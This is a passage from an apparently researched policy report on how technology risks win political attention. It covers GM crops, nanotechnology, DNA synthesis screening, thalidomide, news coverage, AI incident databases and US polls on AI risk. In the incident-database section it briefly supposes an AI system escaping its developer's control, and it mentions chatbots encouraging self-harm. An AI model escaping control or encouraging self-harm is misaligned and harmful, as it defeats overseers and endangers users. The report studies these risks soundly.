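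The EU resumed approving GM products in 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the earlier delays had broken trade rules. AI Impacts describes the moratorium as still in force, which is true only in the loose sense that EU farmers still grow hardly any GM crops. European livestock do eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

Critics of Europe's rules on GM crops have a strong case that the rules deprived farmers of benefits. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, mostly from outside Europe, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. A 2010 European Commission review of 25 years of research concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.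 If the rules were meant to protect health, the benefits lost were greater than the risk justified.

Defenders can reply that voters are entitled to reject a technology for reasons other than health, as Kahan and colleagues argue about risk disputes generally. This is a reasonable defence of labelling, which lets each shopper decide, but a weaker one of rules that stop other people from growing or buying the crops.

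### Nanotechnology

Campaigners expected nanotechnology to become as controversial as GM food. In the early 2000s the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. The press wrote about "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of self-copying machines that would consume the planet. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed this scenario but recommended caution with loose nanoparticles, whose effects on the body nobody understood well.

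Some events might even have served as warnings. In 2006 around 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and news coverage faded. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused asbestos-like damage. This evidence was much better than Pusztai's, and the material resembled asbestos, which was well known to be deadly, but still no mass campaign followed.

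The rules that did appear were modest. In 2006, Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to disclose their use of nanoparticles. The EU began requiring the word "nano" on cosmetics ingredient lists in 2013, and the United States introduced a one-time reporting duty for manufacturers in 2017.

Nobody has a fully convincing explanation for the public silence about nanotechnology. The term covers thousands of unrelated materials, used in products from sunscreen to tennis rackets, so there was no single product to boycott and no dominant company to blame. Polls in the 2000s repeatedly found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Governments had also learned from the GM dispute and paid for safety research and public consultations early. The public may simply have been right not to worry, since no large disaster has followed. Some supporters of stricter rules would say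 that damage to workers' lungs might take decades to appear.

### DNA synthesis: agreement without a general law

Companies that make DNA to order could, in principle, sell a terrorist the parts of a deadly virus. Scientists drew attention to this risk in 2002, when a team in New York assembled a working poliovirus from DNA bought by mail. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry itself then began to check orders against lists of dangerous sequences.

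A 2004 US law shows how a rule against a hypothetical harm can go wrong. Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The definition covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006.

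Mail-order DNA had not yet harmed anyone when *The Guardian* reported in June 2006 that it had ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, with only 78 of the virus's roughly 185,000 letters, but the report showed that many suppliers were not checking orders. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common precautions. They also wanted well-designed regulation in place before an attack led to worse rules. A government working group preferred voluntary guidance, because officials could update it easily and would not need a new agency to enforce it.

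Support for compulsory screening has since become broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter. Executives of DNA companies also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of predictions about AI catastrophe. The letter avoids the usual dispute over such predictions by stating that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

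The United States still has no general law on DNA screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, 15 months after its own deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

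Privately funded buyers are exempt, as they were from the NIH guidelines half a century earlier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen all buyers, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that few of the more than 700 known suppliers abroad have a publicly identifiable screening system.

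Experts have other doubts about the policy. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but points out that a determined attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers new DNA-printing machines but not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford calls it real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will have enough money.

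Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026. The other has been in committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 18 federal actions on the subject since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most were reports, letters, orders and bills. They blame the lack of a law on a Congress that passes very little, disputes over committee jurisdiction and changes of administration. Low salience probably matters too, since almost nobody votes on DNA screening and a legislator can postpone the bill without an obvious penalty while responsible companies already screen their orders. Mehta and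 Hopkins also warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so industry support does not prove that a rule serves the public.

### Thalidomide and the bill that was waiting

With thalidomide, the harm came first. The drug injured around 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. She could do so because a 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Congress had passed that law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

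In June 1962, Senator Kefauver's colleagues heavily weakened his drug bill. *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July, and by October President Kennedy had signed a stronger version of the bill into law. It required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and to obtain patients' consent to experiments.

Countries with far more thalidomide victims took longer to reform than the United States. Britain set up a voluntary system of drug review in 1963 and passed its Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany, where the drug originated and did the most damage, passed a law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness only in 1976. The amount of harm does not explain this order. The United States already had a bill ready, several years of hearings behind it, and an agency that could enforce the result.

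A disaster can help pass a proposal that was already drafted, even if another would fit the disaster better. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the most important new requirement in the 1962 US drug law concerned effectiveness, because that was already in Kefauver's bill. His proposals to lower drug prices did not survive. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably improving their quality. Other researchers replied that the number was already falling before 1962. Patients who miss out on a useful drug seldom know it, so they are as hard to organise as the people a safety rule protects.

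### The cases side by side

| Case | Alarm and allies | What stood in for a victim | What opponents stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Two chemists, then the NRDC, shoppers and spray brands | Forecast skin cancers | Much for gas makers, little for brands | US ban, 1978 |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then Cambridge residents | Neighbours of a laboratory | Freedom of research | NIH guidelines, 1976; city law, 1977; no federal law |
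| Blinding lasers | Sweden and Switzerland, then the Red Cross and campaign groups | Soldiers who might go blind | A minor weapon | Treaty ban, 1995 |
| Autonomous weapons | Campaign groups, then the Red Cross and about 100 states | Civilians and surrendering fighters | Major military programmes | Agreement to draft rules, 2026 |
| GM crops in Europe | Environmental groups, then supermarkets | Victims of mad cow disease | Seed companies' European sales | De facto moratorium, 1999 |
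| Nanotechnology | ETC Group and few others | Nothing that lasted | Many small product lines | Labelling and reporting rules |
| DNA synthesis | Scientists and suppliers, then AI companies | A posted smallpox fragment | The cost of screening | Condition of federal funding; no general law |
| Thalidomide (US) | An FDA reviewer and the press, with a bill already in Congress | Real victims, mostly abroad | Cost of proving that drugs work | Drug law, 1962 |

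The most useful pattern in these cases is that once the companies and governments that could comply cheaply gave way, the remaining opponents were in a much weaker position. This happened with spray brands, supermarkets and the American military, which all had an easy alternative. Low cost was not sufficient, though, since DNA screening is cheap compared with most safety rules and its supporters have waited two decades for a general law.

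Eight cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. They differ in country, decade and technology as well as on the five points of comparison, so several explanations fit each outcome. Famous disputes also have the same selection problem as famous disasters, and another choice of cases could give a different impression. For example, organisations spent heavily to prevent the Year 2000 software problem because they expected their own computers to fail.

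The cases are not independent. Asilomar gave scientists a model for handling later controversies, the dispute over GM food influenced how governments introduced nanotechnology, and the laser ban encouraged campaigners to seek a similar ban on autonomous weapons. The outcomes also depend on when one assesses them. In 1984 the ozone campaign would have looked like a partial success that had stalled, and the Geneva talks could still end with or without a treaty.

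## How the news covers risks that lie ahead

American interest in the ozone layer faded after 1978, though CFCs kept accumulating in the atmosphere, and revived in 1985 with news of the ozone hole. The economist Anthony Downs had already described this kind of pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that public attention to a domestic problem follows an "issue-attention cycle", which depends more on alarm and boredom than on whether the problem is getting worse.

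### The issue-attention cycle

Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, some experts and interest groups are worried before the public is. Alarmed discovery comes next, often after dramatic events such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, and people are briefly confident that the country can solve the problem. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people like driving. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and by then another problem is usually in the news. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though still more than before its discovery, and most of the agencies that governments set up at the height of concern survive.

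Hogwood and a co-author (1985) found some support for the idea that governments build agencies when public concern is highest. In US federal records, organisational activity in a policy area peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting, or no longer are. An AI catastrophe that has not happened fully meets the first condition, because nobody is suffering from it. It largely meets the second, because many people find AI products useful. The third is less clear. A catastrophe is exciting to imagine, but Downs noted that interest in the riots fell once television stopped showing them, and there is no footage of a disaster that has not happened.

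A harm that has not happened can still go through most of the cycle. Experts can worry in advance, and the ozone campaign shows that a forecast can alarm the public even without a disaster. People may learn about the costs of action unusually early, while the benefits are still in dispute. Each year that passes without the harm gives people another reason to lose interest.

Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than when the public became interested. But the danger from a technology that is still becoming more powerful could keep growing while public interest declines. Campaigners who expect this have good reason to use a burst of attention to secure something lasting, such as an agency or a duty to report accidents.

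### News without a disaster

Nisbet (2006) suggests that media attention to an issue depends on the kind of policy arena, lobbying by interested groups, reporters' need for a narrative and competition from other issues. A forecast that stays the same from year to year gives reporters little to write about, so coverage of a future risk depends on other events.

Expert statements can give reporters an event to cover. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), much media attention then turned to long-term risks and fears of human extinction. Hearings can also provide an event, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee that May. Leaks can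 too. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a letter in which OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery. Reporters sometimes create the event themselves, as *The Guardian* did when it ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA.

Most of these events happen on a date that somebody chose. This helps well-organised campaigners, but also companies, which decide when to launch a product and what to show reporters.

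### "The Day After"

Researchers have measured the effect of one such event unusually well: the American network ABC's broadcast of *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The drama shows a nuclear attack on the United States and what happens to people in and around Kansas City. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, while other researchers say more than 80 million.

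The film was in the news for weeks. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons, who expected it to change minds, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes in the day before and after the broadcast. Conservatives worried that the film would panic the public into opposing nuclear deterrence.

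In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening the film *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. They found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments. They also found no sign of a new mass campaign in communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups.

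The one surprising change helped President Reagan, whose arms policy the freeze campaigners opposed. The share of people who declined to say whether he or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from about 47 per cent before the film to 58 per cent afterwards. Overpeck recounts that Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the film and said that American policy had long aimed to prevent such a war. Campaigners who draw a large audience to their issue may therefore also draw one for their opponents.

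Opinion also had limited room to move. Some polls in 1982 had already found that about eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. Powell reports in a master's thesis that expectations of nuclear war had peaked the same year. A film about a less familiar danger might have more effect, because fewer viewers would already have an opinion.

Surveys that asked different questions found larger changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war changed substantially, and more people intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But people felt less able to make a difference and less hopeful of surviving a war. Many of these changes also occurred among people who had not seen the film, which suggests that the publicity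 had an effect of its own.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a person can become more worried about nuclear war without changing their mind about the best way to prevent it. The timing of the surveys may also matter. Crossen and colleagues began theirs after weeks of publicity, so they would have missed any change it had already caused. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier, but other events could have affected their second survey, such as the Soviet Union walking out of missile talks three days after the broadcast.

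The increase in people's intention to act is less impressive than it sounds, because Crossen and colleagues found no change in what people did.

### Which AI risks make the news

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched a news database for 40 AI-related keywords and managed to download 31,252 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model, GPT-4o, then picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the negative effects and sorted them into seven categories of risk. It found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles. Its sorting agreed closely with the researchers' own on a test sample of 300.

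The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered four of the risks. One article could cover several.

| Risk | South Africa | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 44.6 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Malicious use | 32.5 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
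| Misinformation | 18.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

Economic and social harm, including inequality, was the most covered category of AI risk in South Africa and the United States. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, was the most covered in the other four countries. Failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems, the category closest to what many campaigners fear, appeared in no more than 21.4 per cent of articles in any country. The effect of AI on its users, such as over-reliance, was covered least, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles overall.

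That last figure is probably out of date. The sample ends in October 2024, when the mother of a dead teenager sued the chatbot company Character.AI. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 per cent of the articles they identified, so some of the newspapers that politicians read most may be poorly represented.

In the United States, coverage varied with outlets' political leaning. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 40.2 per cent from centre-right outlets and 36.7 per cent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets had the highest shares of articles on malicious use (43.1 per cent) and on discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent). However, the right-wing group contained only about 460 articles.

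The same category could also cover opposite complaints. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI companies and governments suppressing conservative views, while left-wing outlets wrote about far-right propaganda and lending software that discriminated against people of colour. A campaigner who counted both as concern about bias would overestimate how much the two sides agree. In coverage of unsafe systems, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, while right-wing outlets more often wrote about extinction or loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference but do not count how often it occurs.

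*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 27 countries and uses a different set of categories. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal risks, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that stories about extinction dominate AI news. But the second analysis covers the same period and uses the same collection method as the first, so it would share any bias in the first. Both analyses end before the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

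The available evidence suggests that AI coverage has followed product launches and policy debates more than harms. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research by Xian and others, which found that news about generative AI rose sharply around major breakthroughs and debates on regulation. They also cite Nguyen, who found that 47 per cent of articles focused on AI mentioned risks such as surveillance or cybercrime, but that mentions of risk were falling by 2020 and 2021. Neither result rules out that coverage also responds to harms. A proper test would compare coverage after launches with coverage after harms, but until recently few AI harms were widely known.

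Content analysis cannot show whether any of this coverage changed anyone's mind. American news coverage of nuclear war increased enormously in November 1983, but surveys found no shift in opinion on the arms race. Content analysis also cannot show whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms, which researchers would need experiments to test.

### Press and politicians in Sweden

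If politicians only take up what newspapers already cover, campaigners should seek newspaper coverage first. There is limited evidence from Sweden on how newspapers cover AI risks. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles on AI published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about the subject. The number rose sharply from January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three researchers sorted the articles by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. The largest increase was in articles about short-term risks.

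Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and representatives of non-governmental organisations 10. People who worked in both business and academia wrote the other four. Only 11 articles concerned long-term risk. Politicians, non-governmental organisations and academic computer scientists wrote none of these, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics are leading the Swedish debate on AI and that politicians are relatively quiet. This does not establish that the press took up the issue before politicians did. Who appears on opinion pages depends on who wants to write and whom editors accept, and a politician may work on AI in committee without writing to a newspaper. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, so politicians in Brussels were ahead of the Swedish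 press on regulation.

Research on other subjects has found influence in both directions. According to Bruinsma and colleagues' review, Swedes came to see issues as more important after the traditional media covered them more, while in Britain the press and leading politicians influenced each other. Swedish voters followed the parties' views on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, not the reverse. To find out whether the press or politicians lead on AI, researchers would need to compare dated records of coverage and parliamentary activity, and even then the same product launch might have prompted both.

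### How an AI harm gets recorded

Campaigners who want evidence of harm often turn to public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, whose entries come from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

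*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in an AI incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and record it. The record then has to reach somebody who will disclose or report it. Finally, the database has to pick up the report, which must fit its definition of an incident.

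Differences at each filter compound. Suppose that 90 per cent of one kind of harm passes each of six filters, but only 50 per cent of another kind does. About 53 of every 100 harms of the first kind will reach the database, but fewer than two of every 100 of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, the first would appear in the database more than 30 times as often.

Sudden, novel harms with articulate victims get the most coverage. If an American chatbot produces something shocking, users can see at once that AI is responsible, post it online and talk to reporters in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with credit-scoring software that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The applicants may never learn why the bank refused them, and may not have the money to sue. This account of the biases is argued rather than measured, but parts of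 it are hard to doubt. For example, 123 named people submitted 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 reports.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which allows a partial check on counts based on news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Allowing for delays in news coverage did not raise it much. Some mismatch is expected, because the database includes a few crashes outside California and reporters have little reason to cover minor collisions. Still, the news-based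 count was a poor guide to how often these cars crashed.

The databases can also exaggerate. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering one case each, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people, so most of the increase probably came from entries that summarised a wider pattern. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single company disclosure can therefore change the apparent scale of a harm far more than years of news reports about individual victims.

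Claims can also circulate between databases and newspapers. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that attributed the finding to a "study". Readers would not have known that the evidence came largely from earlier news stories. This looks like the start of what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, even if the claim was true.

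A harm that has not happened cannot pass the first filter. The closest thing to a record of such a harm is a near miss, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control for an hour and damages nothing. Usually only the developer would know about it. California now requires a handful of frontier AI developers to report loss-of-control events to the state, and New York will do so from 2027. Neither law requires anyone to tell the public, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

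## Polls on AI risk and the priority voters give it

In polls, most Americans now say that the government should do more to regulate AI, but few mention AI when asked to name the country's biggest problem, so the issue has low salience. Campaigners who quote only the support for regulation will overestimate how much pressure a legislator feels.

### How opinion has moved

Polls that repeat the same question give the best evidence of a trend. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. Fifty-five per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34 per cent, and the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. On balance, more of the rise came from people who had held no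 opinion than from people who had expected more good.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on annual surveys with Bentley University, describes a similar rise. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good went from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. But it had been 40 per cent in 2023, so there appears to be a backlash only if the comparison starts in 2025. The exception is adults under 30, among whom the share rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

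*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on surveys of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. Because 1,241 people took part in both, the Center could also check how individuals had changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42 to 39 per cent. Both changes could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area, however, rose from 49 to 61 per cent, which is too large a change to be due to chance.

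Individual answers were less steady than the averages. People's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of only 0.64 between the two waves. Some of the change is ordinary survey noise, but it also suggests that many people have not settled on a view.

Support for regulation crosses party lines, though not evenly. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, call it one of the few issues with similar support across parties. In Annenberg's summer wave, however, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Heavy AI users wanted more regulation too, with 63 per cent agreeing.

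### Where voters rank AI

Pollsters measure salience in several ways and get very different results.

The simplest way to measure the priority voters give AI risk is to ask about AI alone, as in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* describes an AP-NORC poll in which voters rated new AI laws alongside other tasks for Congress. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated 16 issues a month before the November elections. Gallup regularly asks, without offering a list, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The answers for February 2026 appear in *Government, immigration top Americans’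 concerns* (2026).

| What people had to do | Source | Result for AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how urgent AI regulation is | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% extremely or very urgent | No other issue offered |
| Rate several tasks for Congress | Boston 25 News, October 2026 | About 40% a high priority | Cost of living, about 80% |
| Rate 16 issues | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% very important to their vote | Economy, 84% |
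| Name the top problem in their own words | *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns*, February 2026 | Below 8% | Government, 29% |

The last figure for AI is an upper limit, because AI was not among the four most common answers and the fourth, inflation, had 8 per cent. In Pew's list AI came 11th of 16, just behind gun policy. Among people backing Democratic candidates, 54 per cent called AI very important, compared with 34 per cent of those backing Republicans.

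These results are compatible. Suppose 100 voters all think AI is very important, but all care more about prices. AI will score 100 per cent when a pollster asks them to rate issues and zero when asked for the most important one. Ratings also exaggerate how much minor issues affect votes, because a respondent can call every issue important, while a voter usually has to choose between two candidates who differ on many issues.

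The number of answers a poll allows also affects its results. In December 2025, 19 per cent of Gallup's respondents named immigration as the most important problem. The same month, 44 per cent mentioned immigration in an AP-NORC poll, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025). AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025) explains that this poll let people list up to five issues for the government to work on. The questions differ in other ways, but an issue that is many people's third or fourth concern will be mentioned more often when they can list several.

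Open questions probably understate concern about AI. They record what comes to mind without a prompt, and someone has to sort the answers into categories afterwards. A worker who expects to lose a job to AI may say "unemployment", and a family that blames a data centre for its electricity bill may say "prices".

Gallup's wording is also poorly suited to measuring concern about future problems because it asks about "today". *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found that few people named global warming or the environment in answer to the usual question, but more did when asked about the most serious problem facing the world in future if nobody acted to stop it. In answer to a related question from Stanford University, 76 per cent wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such problems. The newer wording has its own bias,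 because it asks about the world rather than the country and tells people to imagine that nobody acts. The answers are good evidence that people care about future dangers, but weaker evidence that those dangers will affect how they vote.

Voters seem to be giving AI higher priority. In a presentation from early 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it only 29th of 39 issues but reported that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Such trends are easy to misread if the pollster changes its method. Until June 2025, for example, YouGov asked people in its *Most important issues facing the US* tracker to rate each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally. Since then it has shown them the whole list at once, so part of any jump at that date could come from the new format.

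### The November 2026 exit polls

The strongest claim that AI matters to voters comes from an NBC News exit poll taken at the midterm elections. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as covering both AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter could oppose a nearby data centre and have no view on frontier AI.

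Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. Voters could call any number of issues crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The two reports may not be independent, since American networks have often shared exit poll interviews. When voters had to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

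Even so, 23 per cent is a lot for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections, and it surprised senior congressional staff, whose job is to know what voters want. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November, and only 6 per cent included AI or data centres. This was a defensible forecast of the top three issues, but a poor guide to whether a candidate could safely ignore data centres.

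Campaigners on AI risk would like to interpret the vote against data centres as a vote against AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI, along with anger about energy prices. CBS did find that people who think AI does more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby.

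But few opponents of data centres give distrust of AI as their reason. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults who explained their opposition in their own words. About 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 per cent utility bills. Opponents were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. This correlation may partly reflect people picking up their view of data centres from candidates they already liked.

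### Which worries carry the support

Most concern about AI involves things people can already see or easily imagine. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas over the next ten years, covering seven in its spring wave and six in the summer. The table shows a selection.

| Area | Expect a negative effect (%) | Expect a positive effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69 | 6 |
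| Children's safety online | 61 | 11 |
| Jobs | 58 | 12 |
| Accuracy of news and information | 51 | 12 |
| Mental health | 48 | 17 |
| Household utility costs | 38 | 14 |
| Medical research | 16 | 57 |

None of the 13 areas was a catastrophe, so the list cannot show how fears of different catastrophes compare. YouGov has asked about human extinction in two ways. In one, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,128 adult citizens between 14 and 16 August and had them choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 per cent, climate change by 34, a pandemic by 26, an asteroid by 22, and robots or AI by 16. These figures don't show how likely people think each cause is. Someone who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity would still leave it out if three other causes seemed more likely.

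The second survey, YouGov's *AI* (2026), polled 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Sixty-three per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 57 per cent about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 45 per cent about the replacement of jobs. Only 18 per cent were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and another 27 per cent were somewhat concerned. Yet 75 per cent wanted more regulation, so most of that support must come from people who were not very concerned about extinction.

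Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, found that 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. This is hard to compare with YouGov's 18 per cent because Fox reported no middle answer such as "somewhat concerned", and adding YouGov's "somewhat" group raises its figure to 45 per cent. YouGov also asked about extinction, which is a more severe outcome than AI taking control.

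Agreement is higher still when polls ask about keeping control of AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. People could want human control because they fear an AI takeover or because they want a human to decide on their loan application, and these polls do not separate the two. Campaigners worried about a takeover therefore can't assume that everyone who wants human control shares their concern.

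The voters who most fear an AI takeover also differ politically from those who most want rules. Fox found this fear most common among very conservative voters, at 63 per cent, and 58 per cent of Republicans shared it. In YouGov's extinction question, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats chose AI. This gap is small, but it suggests that a campaign about catastrophe need not depend on the voters who are keenest on regulation.

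People are also less likely to worry about their own jobs than to expect AI to reduce jobs overall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned about their own jobs. If Olson is right that people with a larger personal stake are easier to organise, the 30 per cent figure is more useful to a union than the 70 per cent figure.

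### How wording changes the answer

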